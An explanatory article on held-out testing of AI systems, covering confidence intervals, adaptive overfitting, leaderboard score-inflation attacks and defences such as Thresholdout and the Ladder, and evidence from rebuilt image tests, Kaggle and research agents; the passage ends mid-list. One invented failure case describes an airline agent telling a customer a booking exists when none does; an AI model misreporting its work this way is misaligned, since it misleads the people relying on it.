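# Held-out evaluation and the reporting of failure cases for AI systems

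## What is a held-out test, and what does its score tell you?

A held-out evaluation is a test of an AI system on problems that played no part in building it. Developers or outside testers set these problems aside and use them to score the system only after work on it is finished. The score is an estimate of how well the system will do on other problems of the same kind. Reporting failure cases means publishing the failed attempts alongside the score, so that readers can see what the system gets wrong and judge whether the test was fair.

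Most tests of AI models are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems, each with a rule for grading the answer, that people use to compare models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting model builders do as they please with one part, and using the other part only to rank the results. Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they started as a tool for funding decisions and have become the dominant method for evaluating machine-learning models.

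### Training, development and held-out data

A model learns from examples called training data. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match these examples. Good results on the training data prove little, because a model can get them by memorizing the examples.

Development data are items that a system's builders may freely look at and tune against. The builders run a version of the system on these items, look at what went wrong, change something and run it again.

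Held-out data are items that no person or automatic process may look at or use until the final scoring. In classical machine learning, the share of data held out is set by convention. The textbook for mlr3, an R package, gives the usual rule of thumb as two thirds for training and one third for testing.

For a present-day AI system, development covers a good deal more than fitting a model. Take an invented case that will serve for the rest of this section: an airline wants an AI agent to handle customer requests. An agent is a system that pursues a goal with some independence. It uses tools, such as a search function or a booking database, and works in a loop, choosing each step in light of the last one. Before the airline has a working agent, people have to make at least these choices:

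- what text and which worked examples go into the training data;
- which checkpoint to use, a checkpoint being a copy of the model saved at some point during training;
- how to word the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request;
- how to set up the harness, the software that presents items to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers for grading;
- how much computation the model may spend on reasoning before it answers, and how much randomness to allow in its output.

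The grader, which marks each attempt as correct or wrong, needs settings too. It may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key, or a second language model that follows a written marking scheme. The grader isn't part of the airline's agent, but it belongs on this list because testers who loosen the marking scheme after reading the agent's answers to the test items raise the score without improving the agent.

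Any item whose result guided one of these choices has become a development item, even if the file is labelled as held-out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts tuning on the data used for reporting among the most common and most consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends three separate sets: two to five items for manual trials, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the one reported run. It treats these percentages as a starting point because the absolute number of items matters more.

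The tuning itself is legitimate, because a badly suited prompt gives a poor idea of what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute adapts its set-up to each model for that reason, though it acknowledges that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model to another. But the airline needs to tune on items that are not in the test. If it has written 1,000 items, it might use 800 for development and keep the other 200 unused until the test.

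### Why the held-out items have to stay separate

The argument for holding out test items is statistical. The airline's 200 items are a sample of all the requests customers could bring, and the airline cares much more about that population than about the sample.

Write x for an item and P for the distribution from which items come. Let s(x) equal 1 if the grader marks the system's attempt at x as correct, and 0 if it marks the attempt as wrong. The population accuracy, which nobody can observe, is the expected value of s over that distribution:

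A = E[s(x)], with x drawn from P.

The sample accuracy is the pass rate on the n items in the test:

Â = (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n.

Suppose the airline fixed every detail of its agent before anyone drew the items. Each item is then a random request that the agent has probability A of passing, so the average of n results also has expected value A. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. A single test's score may still be above or below A, but scores are not systematically too high or too low.

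The argument fails once the system depends on the items. The extreme case is a program that stores the 200 requests with their correct answers and does nothing else. Its accuracy is 100% on the sample but close to zero on the population, because almost no real customer will send one of those requests word for word. The items and the arithmetic are fine, but the sample no longer represents the population because the program was built from it.

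*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that the holdout method gives a valid estimate because the predictor is independent of the holdout data. It adds that the standard theorems, which say that a sample average will probably be close to the population average, apply to a function fixed in advance and no longer hold if the choice of function depended on the sample. Dependence much weaker than memorization is enough to break this assumption. According to a Google research post, it breaks when a team changes its model in response to a holdout score. Statisticians call the resulting inflation of the score adaptive overfitting.

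The independence requirement applies to specific test items. The airline's engineers can know that the test will contain refund requests and missed connections, and in the classical set-up the training and test items come from the same distribution by design. But the engineers must not know which refund requests the test contains, or let the system learn this.

This condition is hard to verify for a language model. Such models train on huge collections of text from the web, so, as Hardt points out in his essay, evaluators do not know what a model has already been trained on. Under statistical theory, he writes, test sets should be locked in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. If test items get into the training data, which is called contamination, the tester cannot restore independence afterwards. Some official testing has returned to closed test sets. In July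 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a program, described in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data inside a closed environment. The first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### How much chance alone can move the score

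An unbiased score can still be wrong by several points, because 200 requests are not all requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to say by how much. For items marked simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample accuracy and the population accuracy, is

SE = √(A(1 − A) / n).

Since A is unknown, testers use the observed pass rate instead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate. If testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value.

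Suppose the airline's agent has a true success rate of 80%. Then A(1 − A) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by the 200 test items gives 0.0008, and the square root of that is about 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The interval is therefore about 5.5 points either way. The same agent could easily score 76% on one set of 200 items and 84% on another.

| Number of items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around a score of 80% |
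|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 79% to 81% |

Precision is expensive, as the table shows: halving the interval takes four times as many items.

Comparisons between systems are even less certain, since both scores carry error. Suppose a rival agent scores 85% on 200 items. If the two tests are treated as separate, the standard error of the five-point gap is 3.8 points, and the interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +12, so the airline could not rule out that the rival is slightly worse. Miller recommends comparing the two systems item by item on the same test, which removes some of the noise because the same items tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the interval narrows to about 5.3 points either side of the gap, which still just includes zero.

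The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this grouping in Anthropic models' results, the standard error was three times the naive figure. The airline would have the same problem if its 200 items were ten requests from each of twenty imaginary customers.

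Running each item several times averages out the variation in a model's output from run to run, but the score still depends partly on which items happened to be chosen for the test.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in the model's answers, so its interval is narrower. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ across similar questions is inconclusive. The airline wants to know generalized accuracy, as does nearly anyone who uses a score to make predictions.

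Miller assumes that the questions are random draws from a population he describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, but in practice somebody wrote them. An error bar covers only the error that comes from chance in drawing the questions. If the airline's staff wrote all 200 items as polite, complete requests in good English, the margin of 5.5 points applies only to requests of that kind.

### What the score leaves open

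The largest gap in what a held-out score measures is performance on other kinds of items. NIST observes that claims about AI capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured. For example, a developer may claim mathematical reasoning when the evidence is accuracy at answering math problems. Hardt reports that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, although the ranking of models in image classification carried over remarkably well. So a score of 80% on the airline's test is weak evidence that the system would score 80% at a hotel chain, or at the same airline during a strike.

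Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, arguing that the classical target is the wrong one for generative AI. A test drawn from the same distribution as the training data shows how a model handles inputs similar to those it was trained on. They say people expect these systems to handle tasks unlike any they have encountered, and a test of that ability has to exclude items too similar to the training data. Their argument is persuasive for claims about general ability, but it has less force for the airline, since most of its future requests will resemble past ones.

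The score also doesn't show which items failed. A system that scores 80% on 200 items fails 40 of them. Those failures might be unrelated mistakes, or they might include every request for a wheelchair. The pass rate is the same in both cases, but the airline would respond to them very differently.

The score also counts every mark the grader gave, including any mistaken ones. To find out which items were marked wrong, and whether they should have been, a reader has to check the individual attempts. A failure case is the record of one attempt that the grader marked as wrong, with the input, the output and the grading.

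In a typical customer service case, a customer might ask for a seat on a particular flight. The agent searches, then tells the customer that the flight is booked. The grader checks the booking database, finds no reservation and marks the attempt as wrong. A January 2026 guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar example to distinguish the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent said and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. The pass rate counts this attempt as one failure out of 40, but the airline can see from the record of the attempt that its agent reports bookings that do not exist, which is a worse fault than failing to book and admitting it.

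Records like this take work to produce. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, asks in its evaluation protocol for a written summary of what happened in every failed run and why. Some of those summaries will show a problem with the test rather than the agent. In another flight-booking item from the same Anthropic guide, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the item as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer than the one the item's author intended.

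## Why does consulting a test during development bias its score?

Adaptive overfitting can inflate a held-out score even if the team never trains on or reads a test item. It is enough for the pass rate to influence what the team does next. The size of the effect depends on how the team uses the scores. Picking the best of several versions inflates the score on a large test only slightly, while combining many small apparent improvements can inflate it a lot.

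### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose the airline's engineers have 100 variants of their agent that differ only in the wording of the prompt. Every variant has a true success rate of 80%, so the choice between them makes no difference to customers. The engineers run all 100 on the 200 held-out items and keep the one with the highest score.

Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 100 scores scatter around 80%, and some variants do well only because the test items happen to suit them. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores will be on average about 2.5 standard errors, or 7 points, above the true rate. The engineers will typically see a best score of about 87%, but the agent will still succeed only 80% of the time with real customers.

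For k equally good variants with true rate A, tested on n items, the calculation is

E[best score] ≈ A + c(k) × √(A(1 − A) / n),

where c(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tried | c(k) | Best score expected on 200 items | Best score expected on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 84% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 87% | 81% |
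| 1,000 | 3.2 | 89% | 81.3% |

Because c(k) rises so slowly, a larger test protects well against this kind of selection. With 10,000 items, picking the best of 100 variants adds only about one point to the score.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the top scorer does help. Suppose the true rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and chance adds variation of the same size to the scores. The best of 100 variants will then score about 90% on average but have a true rate of about 85%. The engineers have found a better agent, but half of its 10-point lead over the average is luck. They can get an unbiased estimate by scoring the chosen variant once on new items. If they publish the 90% without mentioning the other 99 variants, readers cannot correct for the luck.

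The assumption of independent mistakes is unrealistic for 100 wordings of one prompt. Most variants will fail the same difficult requests, and an item that every variant fails lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the results of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 7 points to about 3.5. Identical variants would produce no inflation, although their shared score would still have ordinary sampling error.

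*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers overlap heavily in this way, and that the overlap lets a test set be reused more before its scores become biased, both in theory and in experiments. The overlap still leaves room for progress, since two models that agree on 85% of items can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. The paper leaves open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

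The same selection happens on a public leaderboard, where readers look at whichever model is on top. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that this selection overstated the top language model's score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks, after allowing for models that fail the same items. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, their procedure placed 13 of 173 models in the leading tier. But they treat the set of models as fixed, so their figures exclude any gains from developers adjusting a model in response to earlier scores.

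### Climbing a leaderboard without looking at the problem

This kind of adjustment can bias a score much more than selection can. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this in *The Ladder* (2015) for competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and the host keeps the correct answers secret. After each submission, the host publishes a score based on some of these answers. It uses the rest only for the final ranking.

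Their attack needs no knowledge of the subject at all. Take a leaderboard with 10,000 yes/no items, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in all the answers by tossing a coin, submit the list and write down its score. Repeat this until there are 400 lists with 400 scores.
2. Keep every list that scored above 50%. In every list that scored below 50%, reverse all the answers, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%.
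3. For each item, take the answer that the majority of the 400 lists now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's version throws away the lower-scoring lists. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, reverses them instead, so the attacker can use every submission.

The final list will score about 56%. A random list has an expected score of 50% with a standard error of √(0.25 / 10,000), or half a percentage point, so its score differs from 50% by about 0.4 points on average. After step 2, all the differences are above 50%, so each list has about a 50.4% chance of being right on any given item.

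That advantage is tiny for one list, but the majority vote combines 400 lists. On a given item, about 201.6 of the 400 votes will be right on average, compared with 200 for guessing. The number of right votes varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 10. The average lead of 1.6 votes is therefore 0.16 standard deviations, and under a normal approximation, the majority vote is right about 56% of the time.

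In general, the lead grows in proportion to k, the number of submissions, while the random variation in the votes grows only with √k. Each vote's advantage is proportional to 1/√n. Putting these together, the gain is of the order of

(k / √n) / √k = √(k / n).

If the attacker reverses the low-scoring lists, the constant is about 1/π, as long as the gain is small. For k = 400 and n = 10,000, the gain is about 0.2/π, or 6.4 points. If the attacker discards those lists instead, only about 200 votes remain and the score is about 54.5%.

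The attacker's true accuracy stays at 50%. The scores contain information only about these 10,000 answers, so the majority vote is still no better than chance on any other item. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the lists covered 12,000 items, and 4,000 of them counted toward the leaderboard score. That score improved steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to chance. Zheng ran the version with reversal on 1,000 items and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

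The best of the 400 random lists would have scored about 51.5% on its own. The gap is wider with 1,600 submissions, where the best single list reaches about 51.7% and the majority vote reaches about 62%. Rounding the published scores does little to prevent this attack, which works as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√n. That is one percentage point on a test of 10,000 items, and Kaggle published scores to five decimal places.

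An honest team can do something similar to submitting coin tosses. The airline's engineers might try 400 small changes to the prompt, keep each one that raised the held-out score, and ship them all together. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst who works this way. The simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no attribute could predict the label. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Checking each attribute against the holdout set before including it looks like good practice,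 but it biased the score.

### How each released score uses up some of the test

Dwork and colleagues use a counting argument to explain how feedback from a test can bias its score. If the developers have received b bits of information about the test, they could have received at most 2ᵇ different messages, and so could have built at most 2ᵇ different systems in response, assuming that everything else they know is independent of the test items. Each of those systems, considered alone, is unlikely to have a misleading score. But every additional bit doubles the maximum number of possible systems, and so doubles the upper limit on the chance that the one they actually built has a misleading score.

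For a test with 10,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that a fixed system's score is more than five points off to 2e⁻⁵⁰. After b bits of feedback from the test, this limit is multiplied by 2ᵇ, so it stays below 5% for nearly 67 bits. A full score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 different values, or about 13.3 bits, so the guarantee covers five released scores. It covers ten scores if the host rounds each to a whole percentage point, and 66 answers if the host only answers yes or no.

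This calculation assumes the worst case. The guarantee holds for only five full scores, but the sixth system's score may still be accurate, and the majority attack needs about 250 submissions to gain five points on a test of this size. The calculation does show that a host can reduce the problem by releasing less information, as well as by writing more items.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, which they call Thresholdout, lets developers consult a holdout set many times but usually tells them only that nothing is wrong. It compares that set with the development items, of which the airline has 800. Each time the developers ask for a score, a program does the following:

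1. It computes the system's pass rate on the development items and on the holdout items.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, it returns the development rate. It adds a little random noise to the threshold so that developers cannot work out exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

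With a threshold of four points, if a variant scores 82% on the development items and 81% on the holdout items, the engineers would usually get the answer 82%. They learn only that the two sets roughly agree. If a variant scores 90% on the development items and 81% on the holdout items, they would get an answer such as 81.6% and use up one unit of their budget.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the members are test items. If replacing one item barely changes the probability of any answer, developers cannot learn much about individual items from the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that a system chosen using such answers will probably score about as well on new data as on the holdout set.

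Their guarantee covers m questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true rate until the developers have used up a budget of B. Leaving out constants and a further logarithm, the number of holdout items this requires is

n ≈ (ln(m/β) / τ²) × √B.

The part in brackets is roughly what the test would need if the developers had fixed all m questions in advance. The √B accounts for letting them adapt later questions to earlier answers. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, developers can ask a huge number of questions as long as few reveal overfitting.

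The theorem's constants are a serious obstacle. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, it requires about 70 million items. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment with random data used a threshold of four points and only 10,000 holdout examples, a size the proof doesn't cover. Even so, the method prevented the false 63%, and when they planted 20 weakly informative attributes in the data, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

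*The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticizes the budget, arguing that if scientists may explore freely, many of their hypotheses will be bad and the reusable holdout will quickly become unusable. The airline could easily run into this problem. If its engineers tune on the same 800 development items for months, their development scores may become consistently too high. The gap between the development and held-out scores would then exceed the threshold on nearly every question, each question would use up a unit of budget, and the engineers would run out of answers when they most needed them.

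### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence gives up on providing an accurate score for every submission. It tries only to keep the best score accurate. The host chooses a step size η, say one percentage point, and keeps a record R of the best published score. When a new submission scores h, the host applies one rule:

- if h > R + η, round h to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new record;
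- otherwise, publish the old record R again.

If the best reported score so far is 80%, submissions that score 76% and 80.7% are both reported as 80%, while one that scores 81.4% is reported as 81%. The developers therefore don't see small differences, which are mostly noise.

The protection comes from how rarely the record can change. With a step of one point it can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions there are, so the whole history of the leaderboard takes few bits to describe and the counting argument applies. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step size the published record differs from the true rate of the best submission so far by at most the order of

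(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions. The Ladder's error bound depends on k only through a logarithm. In a test of the attack against a version of the Ladder, the bias was no larger than chance would produce for the best of k random lists. A replay of 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality changed the top ten only by a few swaps between nearby places.

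Because the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items, high precision requires a very large test. By Zheng's calculation, a precision of ten points takes about 1,000 items, and a precision of one point takes about a million. An ordinary one-off score needs only about 100 times as many items for the same improvement. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the number of items needed by adding random noise to the comparison and to the published record. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the error on 10,000 items from about 4.6 points to about 2.5. He also proved that no leaderboard whose published scores stay close to the actual test scores can do better than the cube root, so reducing the error further requires some noise.

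Zheng found two further weaknesses, both involving multiple accounts. The guarantee holds for only one account, and the error limit grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. An attacker can also get a score for every submission, as on an ordinary leaderboard, by opening a new account each time.

Zheng also attacked the version that Blum and Hardt had used in their experiments. It has no fixed step size and publishes any improvement larger than one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record holder. Zheng's attacker submits a list that is half yes and half no, and then swaps one "yes" with one "no" at a time. On a test with n questions, the standard error of the difference between two lists that differ in only two answers is about 1.4/n, while a swap that corrects both answers raises the score by 2/n. Each successful swap is therefore published and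 reveals two correct answers. A fixed step size blocks this attack, but the host then has to choose the step before knowing how close the competition will be.

### Why few AI benchmarks use either method

Both methods require a host who keeps the answers secret and controls every use of the test. Many AI benchmarks have no such host. Popular test sets are downloaded millions of times, as Hardt observes in his essay on benchmarks, and anyone with a copy can score a model as often as they like, regardless of any rule about what the leaderboard publishes. Competitions do have a host, but Kaggle has relied mainly on limiting how often teams may submit and on using separate answers for the final ranking. Both measures are easier to explain to competitors than random noise.

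The methods are also too coarse for many tests. MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the cube-root formula suggests a Ladder step of about four points for MMLU and about 17 points for the airline's 200-item test. With steps this large, developers could not tell whether a new version is two points better.

A benchmark that covers mathematics, coding and translation usually reports a score for each, so that users can weigh the parts as they please. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that reporting separate scores weakens the protection the Ladder relies on. With a single ranking, a submission reveals something about the hidden items only if it sets a new record. With several scores and freely chosen weights, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting,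 and each of these reveals something. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows with log k. But once the number of criteria is a sufficiently large multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k, as it does when a host has to answer every question accurately.

Allouah and Duchi tested this with saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker picked two existing models, built thousands of "routers" that each sent every prompt to one of the two at random, and combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The final router came first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. In the other version, the leaderboard showed a router's separate task scores unless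 an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task, and the same thing happened in 95.2% of trials. The final router did not come first on the held-out items in any trial.

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a team would openly make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Blum and Hardt had suggested that it might be rare because researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard shows every score to five decimals. That is plausible for a benchmark with one headline number, but less convincing for a team that studies a table of task scores after every run and uses it to decide what to fix next.

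## How much has repeated use inflated scores in practice?

Repeated use of a test has usually inflated scores much less than worst-case attacks suggest. The main evidence dates from 2019 and comes from image classifiers and Kaggle competitions. Since then, many tests have shrunk to tens or hundreds of items, language models have trained on huge amounts of web text, and AI agents have begun to run long series of experiments against a single score. The newer evidence is more limited, and it includes some cases of serious overfitting.

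### Two rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs that a model sorts into classes, 10 in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in ImageNet. By 2019, researchers had competed on both for almost a decade and commonly tuned their models directly on the test images. If this had caused adaptive overfitting, the models should do worse on new images of the same kind. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both tests in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

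They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, which were an archive called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet. Two of the researchers stood in for the students who had labelled CIFAR-10, and crowd workers checked the ImageNet images under the original instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

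Every model scored lower on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

| Test | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
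| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better ones generally lost less. A straight line fits the relationship between old and new accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a one-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11.

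To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let Â and A be a model's sample and population accuracy for the old test, and Â′ and A′ the same quantities for the new one. Then

Â − Â′ = (Â − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − Â′).

- Â − A is the adaptivity gap. It measures how far tuning on the old test inflated the score, along with any ordinary luck in that test.
- A − A′ is the distribution gap. It is positive if the new images come from a harder population than the old ones.
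- A′ − Â′ is the sampling gap, which comes from chance in drawing the new images.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a score extends at most about one point either way, and the 99.99% interval at most about two.

The other two gaps are harder to separate because nobody can observe A or A′. Recht and colleagues therefore compared older models with later ones. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores the most. Their lead over older models should then have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably harder.

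They supported this with an experiment in which a detail of the image selection procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points. For each candidate image, they recorded what share of crowd workers picked it as an example of its class. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, each with a different average share. Compared with the original test, models scored about 2 points higher when the average share was 93%, 3 points lower when it was 85%, and 12 points lower when it was 73%.

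This argument doesn't fully explain the main result. Recht and colleagues used the version with the 12-point drop for their main comparison, and workers chose its images slightly more often than those in the original test, which averaged 71%. By this measure the new images were no harder. The experiment shows that small choices in building a test can move accuracy by that much, but it doesn't identify the choice responsible. Recht and colleagues also concede that reuse might have contributed about the same number of points to every model's drop, which would leave the models' order unchanged.

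### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because the host normally splits one pool of items at random into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore directly estimates the adaptivity gap. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues collected these differences for 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019).

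In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points of zero and was positive about as often as negative, as it would be by chance. The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was still small. In a competition on predicting insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were about one point too high.

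Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organizers confirmed that the public and private items were not a proper random split. Three others had few test items: one had only 90 public items, and the other two had only 100 and 209 private items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people, so the number of independent items was much smaller.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. The formula for picking the best of many variants also implies that inflation is smaller on larger test sets. If 1,000 submissions each have a true success rate of 80% and make independent mistakes, the highest score will be only about 1.3 points too high on 10,000 items, but more than 10 points too high on 90.

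Some adaptive overfitting probably occurred. In most of the large competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined closely, the public and private scores differed more often than a random split would predict, and the top submissions departed furthest from that prediction. But with hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny difference can be distinguished from chance. The prediction also assumed that submissions were independent, although many competitors use the same software. The effect was too small to change which submissions ranked near the top.

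### Why reuse did so little damage

Several explanations fit these results. Researchers may in effect follow the Ladder's rule by noticing only clear improvements, and when models make the same mistakes, one is less likely to be selected by luck. Recht and colleagues add that researchers produce a limited range of models, because they train them with similar procedures on one fixed training set and discard any that fit it badly. Only models that someone might submit can overfit the test set, and these are far fewer than the possible settings of a neural network.

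A test is also harder to exploit when each question has more possible answers. An attacker on a yes/no test can turn a low score into a high one by reversing the answers, but on a test with 1,000 classes, ruling out one answer leaves 999 candidates. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that if an attacker has no idea which of m answers is correct, the number of submissions needed for a given gain rises at least in proportion to m. This holds as long as the attacker makes fewer than roughly n/m submissions, where n is the number of test examples.

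They also tried to inflate a score on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Their best attack started from a model with about 75% accuracy and considered only the model's two most likely classes for each image. It gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. The formula for the majority attack gives a gain of about 10 points for the same number of submissions on a yes/no test of that size.

Protection depends on how many answers remain plausible to the attacker. Multiple-choice questions with four options therefore get little protection, and even less if a model can already rule out two of them. Open-ended questions should get more. However, extra answer options don't reduce the inflation from picking the best of many variants, since the formula for that inflation doesn't include the number of possible answers.

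### What has changed since 2019

The largest Kaggle competition in the comparison had almost 250,000 public items, so chance moved a score by only about a tenth of a point. The airline's test has 200 items, and some prominent tests of AI agents are even smaller. MLE-bench-30, for example, consists of 30 past Kaggle competitions in which an agent has to build the winning model. The 2019 results offer little reassurance about tests this small, since nearly all the exceptions were small tests.

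Web-scale training weakens the argument from a limited range of models. Developers of language models don't share one fixed training set, and their data may contain the test items themselves. Comparing public and private scores might not reveal this at all, because if a model trained on both parts of an old competition, both scores would be too high by about the same amount.

The amount of feedback has also grown. A person might try a few variants in a day, while an agent can train and score hundreds of models without supervision, using each score to decide what to try next.

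### Overfitting by automated research agents

In MLE-bench, an agent writes a program that trains a model and then scores the result on validation data set aside from the training data. It keeps revising and rescoring, usually for 24 hours, and then submits the version with the best validation score. The benchmark grades this version on separate test data and checks whether it would have won a medal in the original competition.

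Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tracked an agent called AIDE through 24-hour runs. Its medal rate kept rising when judged by its own validation scores, but its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

They then measured how much the agents lost by using validation scores to choose their final version. They left each search unchanged but picked the final version by its test score, which a real competitor could not do. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. When test scores also guided the search, the total gain was 9.4 to 16.6 points, so most of the loss came from the final choice.

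These figures are an upper limit on what a better choice could gain, and they don't measure how much the validation scores were inflated. The version with the highest test score among many candidates also owes part of its lead to luck, as the best of 100 prompts does. Toledo and colleagues still describe the pattern as systematic overfitting.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, dispute that diagnosis in *AIRA2*. They first reproduced the problem by letting agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. The agents' average position on the Kaggle leaderboard, where 100 is the top, was 56.8 after 24 hours and no better after 72 hours, at 56.3.

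The researchers then took scoring out of the agents' hands. They split the labelled data once and kept the split for every candidate:

- 80% was for training, and the agents could see it;
- 10% was for guiding the search, and the agents saw only the resulting score;
- 10% was for choosing the final version, and neither the agents nor the search program used it before then.

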